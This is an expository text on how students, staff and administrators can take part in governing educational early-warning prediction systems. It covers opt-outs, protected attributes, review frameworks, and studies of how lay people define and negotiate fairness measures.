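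One of the study's authors nevertheless warned in Inside Higher Ed that rushing to provide opt-outs may hurt students. Another author, Florian Schaub, said in a University of Michigan School of Information article that differences in "opt-out preference rates" could lead to biased models. The survey only weakly supports these warnings, because the groups differed in how often they answered but did not clearly differ in how often they refused. It is better evidence against opt-in rules. Schaub recommends adjusting models carefully and involving students from different backgrounds in setting policy, rather than taking the choice away.

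Trust also affects who agrees. Among the 119 students who completed a follow-up survey, each extra point of trust in the university, on a seven-point scale, more than doubled the odds of agreeing. Black students reported less trust than White students, but only ten Black students completed the survey, and the difference could be due to chance.

Uneven refusal can make a model worse for the groups that refuse most. Li, Brooks and Schaub (2019), in *The Impact of Student Opt-Out on Educational Predictive Models*, found that opt-outs can affect predictions differently for different groups. Suppose a college trains a model on 9,000 day students and 1,000 evening students. Day students who rarely log in to the course website are usually struggling, but many evening students download everything once a week and do well. If 10% of day students and 60% of evening students refuse, 8,100 day students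 and 400 evening students remain, and evening students' share of the data falls from 10% to under 5%.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error, so it will now fit the day students' pattern more closely. Evening students, including those who agreed to share their data, will get more false alarms. Estimates for evening students also become less precise. The margin of error on a rate is proportional to 1/√n, so with 400 students instead of 1,000 it is about 1.6 times as wide. The college could give each remaining evening student more weight, but this would not recover the lost information, and the results could be misleading if the students who refused differ from those who agreed.

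Another approach is to allow refusal for only some purposes. Leong (2015) argues that parents should be able to decline uses that "truly are secondary" to running the education system, but should not use opt-outs to avoid policy questions that affect all students. EdSurge's *Why Opting Out of Student Data Collection Isn't the Solution* (2015), which Leong co-wrote, gives data sharing for purposes unrelated to education as an example of a use parents should control. Early warning systems are harder to classify because they use attendance and marks, which schools must record anyway, to make predictions that families may never have expected.

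Families who cannot refuse individually may try to stop a system altogether. inBloom, a US non-profit, launched in 2013 with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. It offered states and school districts a shared store of student records, which software companies could use with a district's permission. Parents objected to the companies' involvement, the risk of a breach and the storage of sensitive details such as disabilities and disciplinary records. New York's education officials would not let families opt out, so parents took their campaign to the state legislature. In spring 2014 it barred the state from giving student data to inBloom. Other states and districts had already withdrawn, and inBloom announced its closure that April.

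The parents' campaign decided whether the system would exist, but only after others had designed it. An opt-out might have satisfied some families, but it would not have satisfied those who objected to the data store itself. The closure also took the service away from districts that still wanted it.

Consulting students earlier can reveal objections before a system is in use. The Open University, a British distance-learning university, consulted students online while preparing its 2014 policy on the ethical use of student data, but did not give them a share in the decision. Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo, who analysed the discussion, reported concerns about how openly the university used data and whether students could opt out. The policy commits the university to engaging students as active agents in learning analytics, but does not give them a general opt-out.

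Under co-decision, student members could block a data source or insist on an earlier deletion date. This would protect even students who had never heard of the system, but a few student seats without a veto would not guarantee that protection. A collective rule can also allow some individual choice. For example, the model could use everyone's attendance data, but students could refuse to share their scores with teachers.

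### Protected attributes: predicting and checking

A system can use a protected attribute such as race in two quite different ways. If race is a predictor, it can change a student's score. If the school holds race only for checking, analysts join it to the scores afterwards to see, for example, whether the system misses more students in one group. With A for the attribute and X for all the other records, the two kinds of score are

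- attribute used to predict: S = f(X, A)
- attribute held for checking: S = f(X)

In either case, analysts who hold A can compare flag rates and errors across groups. As an intermediate option, developers can use the attribute during training to limit gaps between groups but leave it out when they score students.

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested how including protected attributes as predictors affects dropout models at a large US public university. They trained the models on earlier students and tested them on those who entered in autumn 2018, 14,275 on campus and 6,939 online. One version of each model included gender, high financial need, under-represented minority status and first-generation college status, and the other left them out.

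Including the attributes made a negligible difference. On campus, the versions with and without them were both 83.9% accurate and found 54.1% of the students who dropped out. Flagging nobody would have been 83.1% accurate. Online, the attributes changed accuracy and the share of dropouts found by only 0.2 percentage points. They did not significantly change the gaps between groups.

Yu and colleagues still favour including the attributes, partly because doing so slightly lowered the risk rankings of groups with higher dropout rates. First-generation students on campus, for example, moved down an average of 62 places. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness, which makes sense if being flagged carries a stigma. But if flagged students get tutoring, the change is a small loss, because first-generation students dropped out more often than others (17.9% against 13.5%) and would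 now have lower priority for help.

Yu and colleagues also argue that deliberately leaving out protected attributes can be a "colorblind" approach that ignores structural inequality. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, reply that including them can also lead people to ignore it. An adviser who learns that race raised a student's risk score may blame the student's culture and overlook what the school is doing wrong.

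Their main objection is practical. Advisers can help a student attend more often, but they cannot change the student's race and can rarely end a student's homelessness. If homelessness causes absences, a model that includes both may give homelessness some of the weight that attendance would otherwise get. The student's score will then improve less when their attendance improves. Conversely, a wealthy background can make a failing student's score look better and hide their need for help.

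The outcomes used to train a model may be unfair. Baker and colleagues describe a study in which race improved predictions of course grades even among students with identical assignment marks and participation. If teachers graded some groups more harshly, the model learned to predict the teachers' bias. Telling those teachers that the students are at risk could reinforce that bias. Racial categories are also crude. In Seattle, for example, nearly 40% of students classed as Black speak a language other than English at home.

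Baker and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed on whether protected attributes make predictions more accurate. One earlier study found that including race substantially improved predictions of college grades, but it used far less other data about students than Yu and colleagues did. Protected attributes may therefore improve predictions most when a college knows little else about its students, such as before their first grades, when they have also had the least chance to show that a prediction is wrong.

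Leaving out demographic attributes does not remove group differences. Researchers writing in Education Next (2021) found that Black students had lower predicted chances of graduating than other students, and warned that removing demographic data would not be enough to address the harm of an "at risk" label. Other records can also stand in for the missing attribute. Baker and colleagues call a record a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because of its link to the attribute, as a postal code may do for race or income, and they would treat proxies with the same caution as the attributes. Absences are different because they predict dropout among both rich and poor students, and schools can do something about them. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a record is a proxy.

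Baker and colleagues conclude that schools should generally use demographic data to check models, not to make predictions. This is the stronger position for an early warning system with plenty of academic records, because Yu and colleagues found that leaving out demographic data barely reduced accuracy. But schools would still need to collect the data, since a school that deletes race from its records cannot find out how many Black students its system misses. It could let analysts use the attribute for audits while hiding it from advisers. Students who withhold the attribute would also be missing from the audit, so if some groups refuse more often than others, the audit could miss errors that their refusal helped cause.

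### Putting an early-alert system through a review

Several frameworks turn these questions into a procedure. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, propose one called LEAGUE, which stands for lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. They apply it to an imagined system for first-year courses that gives each student a weekly score from 0 to 100, based on four warning signs:

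- no login to the course website for seven days
- two missing assignments
- attendance below 75%
- a course average below 70%

Students who score 60 or more appear on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser should contact them within 48 hours.

A committee using LEAGUE would first map the data and the people affected. For lawfulness, it would check that the college has authority to combine the records and decide whether the score becomes part of a student's educational record, in line with laws such as FERPA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. For equity, it would examine the login rule, since a student who studies offline or shares a computer may seem inactive. For agency, it would require a plain notice to students and a way for them to question an alert. For governance, it would name who may change the cut-off and who answers for errors. For utility, it would require evidence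 that the alerts improve support, and for ethics by design, it would have the wording of messages tested and staff trained before launch. The committee would then approve, revise, pilot or pause the system, and review it again later.

Suppose the committee decides to drop the login rule. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar do not specify how the signs add up, but if each is worth 25 points, a score of 60 requires three of the four. A student who has not logged in, has missed two assignments and has a low average gets 75 points and a flag. Without the login rule, the same student gets 50 points and no flag, and only students with all three remaining signs reach the cut-off. Dropping the rule would reduce false alarms among students who work offline but leave some at-risk students unflagged, so the committee should reconsider the cut-off when it chooses the data.

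Varadaraju and Vijayakumar suggest that students lead LEAGUE's review of agency, while the registrar, the chief information officer, teaching staff, institutional researchers and an ethics committee lead the other reviews. They present this division as a starting point. It does not give students a veto over a data source, and LEAGUE does not settle who has the final say.

Older guidance addresses many of the same issues. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar judge that the code of practice from Jisc, which supports digital technology in British universities, deals fully with law, equity and governance but only partly with student agency and educational benefit. In their comparison, only LEAGUE covers all six areas, but they chose the areas to fit it. SHEILA, a European project, based its framework on interviews with university leaders. The framework sets out steps for writing a local policy and the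 problems a university is likely to meet.

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar describe LEAGUE as a conceptual model and report no trial at any institution. They call for case studies at a range of universities, which could show whether committees that use it choose different data from committees that do not.

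## Turning ideas of fairness into measurable criteria

A student on a college's review committee says, "Having a job should not get me flagged." The student has named one group, but an analyst cannot test the statement until someone also specifies a comparison group, a measure and the largest allowed gap. Methods of asking people about fairness differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the people being asked.

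### Three ways to ask

The quickest method is to offer the student a menu of fairness measures, such as equal flag rates and equalized odds. A facilitator explains them, and the student picks one. The choice is explicit, and an analyst can compute the chosen measure straight away. But the student has to understand the measures and can't choose one that isn't on the menu. For example, a student who wants the college to stop using employment data can't express that by choosing a comparison of flag rates.

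In another method, people judge individual predictions or choose between rival models without having to learn the definitions, and analysts infer which measure best fits their choices. This captures reactions to concrete cases, even from people who would struggle to state a principle. But one choice can fit several principles. Suppose model A flags 25% of the working students who go on to graduate and model B flags 15%, but B misses more of the working students who drop out. A student who picks B may want equal false-alarm rates across groups, fewer flags for working students, or fewer flags for everyone. Analysts can use more comparisons to tell these motives apart, but only if they have thought of the motives beforehand.

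People can also build their own rule. Such a rule can include conditions and exceptions that no standard measure contains, and it can address how a model works. Building one takes longer, and most people need help, so the helper may write part of the rule. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that this method is still worthwhile because the other two limit people to measures that experts have already defined.

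Which fairness measure people appear to prefer may depend on how researchers study their preferences. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier survey of 100 people about predicting crime and skin cancer, in which demographic parity was the most popular of four measures. Its researchers inferred people's preferences from their choices between predictions. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) instead explained eight measures directly, including demographic parity, to people judging credit ratings. None of the 26 people whose answers they analysed chose demographic parity. The decisions and the participants also differed, so the method is only one possible reason for the different results.

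### From a plain sentence to a computed result

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues recruited 18 people with no AI training and worked with each for about 95 minutes. The participants judged a credit-rating model, not an educational one. The researchers had trained it on a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 characteristics such as savings, age and type of job. It predicted whether an applicant's credit was good or bad and was right 76% of the time.

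The researchers began each session by showing the participant sample applicants, with the model's prediction and the true result for each. They explained in everyday language what the applicants' characteristics meant, how much weight the model gave them and which ones the law protects. The participant then went through four steps.

1. The participant explained what fairness meant to them. One worried about a built-in bias against women. Another, an immigrant, spoke of having been rejected for that reason.
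2. The researchers gave the participant cards that explained eight existing measures with pictures. They presented the measures as examples that might help, not as replacements for the participant's own idea. They also explained that the participant could set a limit, from 0% to 100%, on how much unfairness to accept.
3. The participant turned the idea into a rule in prototype software. They could choose a characteristic, mark which values to protect (one participant chose ages under 25 and over 65), and then pick a measure, combine several or build a new formula. They could also write rules about the model's workings, for example that gender should carry no weight. If the software could not express an idea, the participant described or sketched it, and a researcher put it into testable form for the participant to confirm.
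4. The software computed whether the model passed. The researchers programmed any unsupported rules on the spot.

The 18 participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each. Only 15 used an existing measure unchanged, and 13 of those protected people on grounds other than the usual legal ones. For example, one participant required that unskilled workers with good credit be as likely to get a good rating as other people with good credit. Another 8 criteria combined existing measures, and 6 were new formulas for judging the model's results. Three of the new formulas measured how often the model wrongly rated good borrowers as bad, without comparing groups.

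The largest group, 18 criteria from 12 people, concerned how the model reached its decisions, so a list of outcome measures would have missed all of them. Ten banned the use of certain information, such as gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone. Others ranked the information, for instance by requiring credit history to count the most.

Participants afterwards averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts. They rated the mental demand at about 12 on a 21-point scale, though their overall workload score was only 7. So with the right help, people without training can write rules that a computer can test.

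The software's help relied on choices that participants may not have noticed. It scored a set of rules about the model's workings by the share that the model met, so a model that met three of five rules scored 60%. This gives a ban on using gender the same weight as a ban on using telephone records. When a participant defined a group that did not appear in the data, the software generated artificial applicants to compute a result. A college that did this for a small group of students would be testing its system partly on artificial student records.

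### Who wrote the rule about jobs

Suppose the college checks the working student's complaint against 1,000 students who graduated, 200 of whom had jobs. The system had flagged 50 of the students with jobs and 120 of the 800 without. Since all of them graduated, every flag was a false alarm.

- With a job: 50/200 = 25%
- Without a job: 120/800 = 15%
- Gap: 10 percentage points

The facilitator has proposed a largest allowed gap of 5 points, so the system fails. Most of this rule came from the facilitator.

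| Choice | In this rule | Who made it | What else it could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Having a job | Student | – |
| Definition of a job | Any paid work | Facilitator | At least 15 hours a week |
| Comparison group | Students without jobs | Facilitator | All students |
| Whose flags count | Those of students who graduated | Facilitator | Those of every student |
| Measure of the gap | One rate minus the other | Facilitator | One rate divided by the other |
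| Largest allowed gap | 5 points | Facilitator | None |

Counting only graduates makes sense if the student is complaining about false alarms. But the student may have meant that a job should never count against anyone, and the natural rule would then be to remove employment from the model's data. The system could follow that rule and still have a 10-point gap, for example if working students miss more classes and the model counts absences.

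The same system can pass or fail a fairness test depending on which rates are compared. A common legal benchmark treats a system as fair if one group's rate of favourable results is at least 80% of the other's. Suppose a system flags 25% of students in one group and 15% in another. If the favourable result is not being flagged, the rates are 75% and 85%, and the system passes because 75/85 is 88%. Comparing the flag rates instead gives 15/25, or 60%, so the system fails.

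Chance also matters if the college wants to know how the system will treat next year's students. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3.5 to 16.5 points. The college could fail any system whose measured gap exceeds 5 points, or only those whose entire interval lies above 5. This system fails the first test and passes the second, and few students would think to specify which test they meant.

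Finally, the college could satisfy the rule in two ways. It could bring the gap down to 5 points by removing 10 false alarms among working students, which would lower their rate to 20%, or by adding 40 among the other students, which would raise theirs to 20%. The second option would help nobody. A student who saw both might add a limit on false alarms for everyone, much like the three Glasgow criteria that did not compare groups. The facilitator should therefore show the student what the rule permits before recording it as the student's view.

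### Which groups, measures and limits people choose

The other Glasgow study left more of these choices to participants. Luo, Nakao and colleagues recruited 30 people without AI training and used the same German credit data. In sessions of nearly two hours, each participant selected and ranked the characteristics that mattered for fairness, then matched each one to a measure and set a limit. Participants could then change their rankings.

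Experts who audit this dataset usually check age, gender and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants in the analysis chose six characteristics on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common, with 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. But 15 also chose whether the applicant had a telephone on record, and 12 chose the number of dependants. Some objected to considering the telephone because it seemed irrelevant to repaying a loan. If a college let students choose the groups for its audit, they might likewise include characteristics that experts don't usually check, such as whether a student has a job.

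Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness measures for different characteristics. Across 128 pairings of a characteristic with a measure, participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a person's prediction stay the same if only that characteristic changes. Measures of their own design, mostly combinations of existing ones, came second (28), followed by equal opportunity (20). Ten people changed their ranking by the end, so a survey that asks only once may record preferences that people would later revise. A college would still have to reduce these choices to a few rules, for instance by negotiation, as in the EARN framework from the same research group.

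The limits were strict, averaging between 3% and 6% for the most common pairings, while experts often accept gaps of 10% or 20%. These averages come from only three to six people each, and a limit of 5% does not mean the same thing on every measure, as Luo, Nakao and colleagues acknowledge. Limits this strict also require a lot of data. If two groups of 100 people have the same true rate of 75%, their measured rates will differ by about 5 points on average by chance. A small college that adopted a 3-point limit would often reject a system that treats both groups alike.

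The study also restricted what counted as an answer. The researchers excluded four of the 30 participants from the analysis because those four wanted to judge the information going into the model, not its results. Excluding them was consistent with studying outcomes, but the later study, which offered rules about both inputs and outcomes, suggests that their view is not unusual. A college that asks only about outcomes may wrongly conclude that few students care about anything else.

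Sasaki and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to find out whether such preferences vary between countries. Respondents read explanations of four measures and picked the fairest for each of three decisions: hiring, an award for employees and an art prize for students. The measures were equal opportunity, equalized odds, demographic parity (which the survey called "equal ratio") and "equal number", which requires selecting the same number of people from each group, regardless of group size.

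Respondents in France most often chose equal number, while those in Japan and the United States most often chose equal opportunity. Respondents in China favored equalized odds overall, though this varied with the decision. Choices differed more by country than by gender or religion. Only 30% to 40% of respondents in each country chose the same measure for all three decisions, so a person's preference about hiring does not reliably predict what they would want in a school.

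These results cover only the 1,533 respondents who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. Each question had four options, so someone guessing at random would pass about one time in nine. In France only 241 people passed, and if the other 759 were all guessing, about 100 of the 241 probably passed by luck. That weakens the evidence for a distinctive French preference for equal number, which Sasaki and colleagues suggest may have been chosen because it is the easiest measure to understand. The English questionnaire printed with the study also describes equal ratio in the words used for equal number, although the worked example below it is correct. If respondents saw that version, some may have confused the two. The survey is good evidence that people find a menu hard to use without a facilitator, but weaker evidence of what each country considers fair.

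Both Glasgow studies concerned credit, and two of the survey's three decisions concerned work. The third, an art prize, involved students, but the question was whether those with artists for parents had an unfair advantage, which is very different from predicting who will drop out. Credit also differs from schooling because everyone who applies for a loan wants a good rating, whereas students don't apply to be flagged, and a flag may bring either tutoring or stigma. In a college, a rule that protects good borrowers from a bad rating would protect students only from being flagged wrongly. The Glasgow participants were also adults, mostly with degrees, so the studies provide little evidence of what children or their parents would choose. The method may transfer to schools better than the particular measures and limits.

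### Equality, equity or need

Evidence from students is scarcer. *Perceived Fairness and Acceptance of AI-Mediated Decisions in Education* (2025) calls the way students judge such decisions "not well understood", and it proposes a theory but reports no data. The best evidence on early warning systems comes from Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2023), in *Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures*. They asked German students who should get help once a university has predictions, a question that comes before any choice of measure.

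In early 2022 they surveyed 1,378 students through an online panel. Each student read one of six versions of a story about a university that could not afford to offer support to everyone. Either an AI system or university staff predicted every student's performance from records such as exam results. The university then applied one of three rules:

- equality: all students may sign up for support, whatever their prediction
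- equity: only students with a good prediction may sign up
- need: only students with a poor prediction may sign up

"Equity" here means reward for merit, which is almost the opposite of its usual meaning in American education. Students rated the rule's fairness by scoring their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5.

| Rule | AI predicts | Staff predict |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3.26 | 3.31 |
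| Need | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Equity | 2.72 | 2.69 |

Equality scored highest, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. It made no significant difference whether AI or staff made the predictions. The gap between need and equity was small, and was statistically significant only when AI made the predictions. Students of science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine rated the need rule 0.16 points higher than other students did, but field of study made no difference to the other ratings.

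The sample was 73% women, who rated the equity rule about 0.3 points lower than men did. A balanced sample would raise the equity rule's average by less than 0.1, so the equality rule would still lead. Self-interest also explains little of the pattern. Students who expected an AI to predict that they would drop out had the most to gain from the need rule, but they rated it only slightly higher than other students did, and that difference could be due to chance.

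Most early warning systems follow the need rule, which students on average rated slightly below the middle of the scale. Lünich and colleagues point out that a university does not need predictions to allocate support if everyone can sign up for it. These students rated open sign-up highest, but a committee that starts by asking which fairness measure the system should satisfy has already passed over that option.

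The equality rule had an advantage in the survey, though, because the story left out what would happen if too many students signed up. In practice the university would need a queue, a lottery or some other rule, since it could not help everyone, and a queue may favour confident students who already know how to get help. Each student also rated only one of the three rules, so nobody compared them. Students might judge the need rule more kindly if they knew that open sign-up left struggling students without a place. The survey did not test mixed rules, such as open sign-up with some places reserved for students at high risk.

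Marcinkowski also co-led a project at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf that built models between 2021 and 2024 to predict the academic performance of the university's students. According to the project's final report, *Responsible Academic Performance Prediction (RAPP)*, by Conrad, Marcinkowski and colleagues, student surveys influenced what the models predicted. Students preferred predictions on a scale, such as an expected final grade, to yes-or-no predictions, and the project trained models of both kinds. But the researchers took the fairness measure, equalized odds, from the technical literature.

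*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (Dunkelau and Duong, 2022) describes two views of student records. Under the first, all groups are really equal and any difference in the records comes from bias. Under the second, the records are accurate, so differences between groups are real. The project adopted the second view because exam results are already final when the system makes its prediction, and it treated any discrimination in grading as something the system could not address. Equalized odds suits this view because it allows the system to flag groups at different rates when their outcomes differ.

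In the university's computer science records, 21% of German men had completed the bachelor's degree, compared with 12% of foreign women, so the project had to choose between fairness measures. Of the models the project tested, only decision trees, which sort students through a series of simple questions, met equalized odds. They were also among the most accurate at predicting dropout.

A student who believed that lecturers marked foreign students harshly would reject the premise that the records are accurate, and might want a different measure. This disagreement is about the university, and students may know things about it that the literature does not cover. Dunkelau and Duong called for more research on whether people perceive equalized odds as fair in this setting. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a case study of the lending organisation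 Kiva, recommends checking both the figures and people's perceptions. In a college, that would mean asking students whether they consider the flags fair even after the system passes its numerical test.

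## Reaching agreement among students, educators and administrators

Students and staff who have each worked out what they consider fair will often disagree, but an early warning system has to run on one set of rules. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes two traditions for resolving such disagreements. In social choice theory, people's preferences are combined with a formula, as in an election. In deliberation theory, which grew out of dissatisfaction with such formulas, people weigh competing views together and may change their minds. A group can also combine the two by discussing first and then voting.

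### From private rankings to one rule

Suppose a college asks four students, two teachers and an administrator to choose the cut-off at which a student is flagged and offered tutoring. An analyst explains what each cut-off would do, and each member ranks the options privately. The members then discuss and revise their rankings, and the group decides by vote, consensus or weighted count.

Unequal knowledge does the most damage in the first two steps. An administrator who has used the dashboard for years can tell when the analyst has left out an awkward consequence, but a first-year student probably can't. Ranking options privately means students don't have to contradict someone who marks their work, but it doesn't help a student who has misunderstood an option.

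Status matters more once people start talking. Students may keep quiet in front of teachers, and junior teachers in front of senior ones. This also makes revised rankings hard to interpret, because a student who switches sides after a teacher has spoken may have learned something or may have given in.

The voting rule can decide the result. On a committee of four students, two teachers and one administrator, the students can outvote the staff if each member has one vote. If each of the three groups instead gets a third of the vote, the administrator counts as much as all four students, and the staff can outvote the students two to one. Consensus gives every member a veto, but it favours those who like the current cut-off, because the cut-off stays in place if the talks fail.

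According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, good deliberation requires that participants have relevant information, get a roughly equal hearing, and aim at the common good rather than their own advantage. People must also be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. Small groups can meet these conditions more easily than mass consultations, but they represent fewer people.

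### Three teams negotiate a fairness measure

EARN, short for "explain, ask, review, negotiate", is a procedure for turning individual preferences into an agreed fairness measure. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested it with 18 people without AI training, using the German credit data that the same group used in its later studies of individual preferences. All 18 took part as people affected by credit ratings, and no lender was present. The study therefore shows only how equals negotiate, not how people with unequal power, such as students and administrators, would do so.

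Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and a program that explained eight measures through charts and individual cases. They ranked their top three and set limits on the unfairness they would accept. Three measures dominated the first choices:

- **Conditional statistical parity:** groups get good ratings at the same rate once the comparison is restricted to people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job.
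- **Counterfactual fairness:** a person's rating stays the same if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status changes.
- **Consistency:** people with similar records get the same rating. The program compared each applicant with the five most similar ones.

For an early warning system, with L as the relevant characteristic, conditional statistical parity becomes

P(D = 1 | L = l, a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, b)

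For example, the system would flag equal shares of men and women among students taking the same number of courses.

Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first choice each. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although researchers use it most. Supporters of conditional statistical parity thought it fairer to compare people with similar jobs or savings. One participant objected that age can affect credit history and employment, so comparing only people who match on these can hide a bias against the young. A college would have the same problem if it compared only students with equal course loads and one group took fewer courses because more of its members had to work.

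The researchers then formed three teams of six, splitting up like-minded people so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person did not turn up. The researchers gave the teams an hour and required every member to approve the result.

Team 1 decided mostly by voting. It dropped the least popular measures, then split three to three in a run-off between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The members' private rankings show how much the result depended on the counting method.

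| Method | Result in Team 1 |
|---|---|
| First choices | Conditional statistical parity 2, counterfactual fairness 2, two others 1 each |
| Three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third | Conditional statistical parity 11, counterfactual fairness 8, consistency 7 |
| Run-off between the two leaders | 3–3 |
| Unanimous agreement | Both measures, in sequence |

The team agreed to check conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness as a backup. One member suggested applying the backup when somebody complained, which would make it a kind of appeal.

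Each member of Team 2 presented and defended their top three measures in turn, but nobody changed their position. A vote failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. The team ended the deadlock by adopting conditional statistical parity, followed by both of the other measures. A few people did most of the talking in Team 3's debate. That team put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, to cover at least age and gender.

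Luo and colleagues conclude that people without AI training can reach a consensus unaided, and all three teams did. But although 16 of the 18 participants had privately ranked at least one measure of the model's errors, such as equal opportunity or equalized odds, among their top three, none of the teams' agreements included one. This is probably because these measures were mostly second and third choices. A college that adopted any of the three agreements would not check whether its system missed more students in one group than in another. Team 1's agreement included none of the three measures that one of its members had ranked.

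The study also reports no agreed limit on the gap between groups, so an analyst could not yet test a system against the teams' rules. Participants had privately accepted an average gap of 9% between groups and 13% between subgroups such as young women, but individual limits ranged from zero to about 30%.

Combining measures can also postpone a conflict. Suppose a college's model ignores sex but flags more men than women among students with the same course load. The model passes counterfactual fairness, at least in the simple form the program computed, but fails conditional statistical parity. The college could even out the flags by setting different cut-offs for men and women, but then changing nothing but a student's recorded sex would add or remove a flag in some cases. Team 1 and Team 3 would have to settle this differently, since they put the measures in opposite orders.

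### Students and faculty build admissions models

In *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023), nine master's students and seven faculty members at a US public university examined how one of its master's programmes chose its students. The researchers kept the two groups apart because some of the students might take a course with one of the faculty members. They ran four online sessions of up to two and a half hours.

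Participants began with a model trained on 2,207 past applications, which showed how much each of 18 characteristics had counted in earlier decisions. Each person then privately chose which characteristics a model should use and gave reasons. A shared whiteboard displayed everyone's choices, and the group discussed them and decided by majority, with the facilitator breaking ties. The software trained one model for each person and one for the group, and participants compared the models' decisions on anonymised applicants with those of the admissions committees.

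Seeing the results changed some participants' minds. One student had valued awards in the abstract but found them "completely irrelevant" when she read actual profiles. Another participant had left out whether applicants were the first in their family to attend college, but changed their mind after seeing that the group's model did not penalise first-generation applicants. Fifteen of the 16 participants wanted this characteristic in the model, though several considered it a poor substitute for social class.

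Students and faculty disagreed about which of the model's errors were worse. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted more of the applicants whom past committees had rejected, because this gave people a chance. Faculty generally thought these admissions were the worse error, and one argued that the university would be at fault if a student it had admitted could not succeed. Zhang and colleagues had no records of how rejected applicants would have done, so an "error" meant only that the model's decision differed from a past committee's. One student saw these differences as a way to correct the committees' bias.

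Students and faculty met in separate sessions, so nobody had to resolve their disagreement. If all nine students had voted one way and all seven faculty members the other, the students would have won on a simple count, while giving each group equal weight would have produced a tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest either joint discussions or a weighted vote, and say representatives of the affected groups should help choose the method.

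Differences of status remained within the separate groups. One faculty member thought the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admissions, put Indigenous applicants at a disadvantage. She said afterwards that she had looked away from the screen, hurt, while a colleague defended the test, and she pointed to differences in seniority among the faculty in the room. Faculty discussion of gender and ethnicity, which the university may not use in admissions, soon stalled, but a few people said more in private interviews. Asking people privately after the discussion may therefore be as useful as asking them before it.

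Senior participants also had trouble understanding the material. One faculty member declined to use parts of the software because "that makes me feel stupid", and another said the screen on fairness measures was too advanced for him. Participants generally struggled with equal opportunity and demographic parity, so the facilitators moved the conversation to subjects such as class and diversity. People had a lot to say about which applicants deserved consideration, but these groups did not choose a fairness measure.

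Participants changed their own models, but Zhang and colleagues report no change to the admissions process. A faculty member mentioned that the programme had already stopped using the GRE. Proposals from the sessions included a tool to alert reviewers to their own biases, more outreach and better funding for admitted students. All the students in the study had been admitted, so the sessions included no rejected applicants.

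### Writing rules for AI use in class

Two studies went further and produced rules that took effect. Both studies were about when students may use generative AI in coursework, so they test ways of writing rules together but provide no direct evidence about fairness in prediction.

PolicyCraft is a website where a group drafts rules by debating specific cases. Suppose a draft lets students use AI freely for coding assignments if they acknowledge it. A student who sees a problem adds a case that the draft allows but perhaps should not. Others vote on whether to allow the case, whatever the draft says, which separates disagreement about what should happen from disagreement about the draft's wording. They see each other's votes only after casting their own. If most of them would ban the case, the site marks the mismatch and anyone can edit the draft.

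In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided the students in two university classes. Half used the full site for three days, and the others used a version without the tools for cases. Each group then voted on its rules.

| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
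| Rules with majority support | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Average disagreement (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The last row uses entropy, a measure of how evenly votes divide. If u is the share of votes in favour of a rule and d the share against, then

disagreement = −(u log₂ u + d log₂ d)

A tied vote scores 1 and a unanimous one scores 0, whether the students unanimously accept the rule or reject it.

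Working from cases clearly helped in Class 1, where it doubled the number of rules with majority support. In Class 2 it added only one such rule, and the gap in success rates arose mostly because the other group proposed more rules that failed. Students also influenced others in their group, so the experiment in effect compares two groups with two others, and a few persuasive students may explain some of the difference. Students who worked from cases found it significantly easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. Outside students who rated the finished rules found no significant difference in quality, and some thought the case-based sets were too long to remember.

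A committee on an early warning system could work similarly, voting on whether to flag individual hypothetical students before it writes a rule. This might suit decisions about data or appeals, but it would work less well for choosing a fairness measure, because a gap between groups doesn't show up in any single case.

In *Participatory, not Punitive*, Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) tried to reduce the influence of status by holding workshops without teachers. Eight graduate students who had taken a design course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, attended three workshops led by two fellow students in spring 2025. The course's instructor, who was also one of the researchers, could see only transcripts without names.

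Several students spoke frankly about breaking course rules, and some said that ChatGPT had done nearly all the work on an assignment. The students drafted 40 rules, which the researchers reduced to ten. One of the ten would have students submit a summary of two or three sentences instead of full chat logs. (Students in one of the PolicyCraft groups had also rejected a chat-log rule, by 13 votes to 4.) Another would require instructors to disclose their own use of AI if they expect students to do so.

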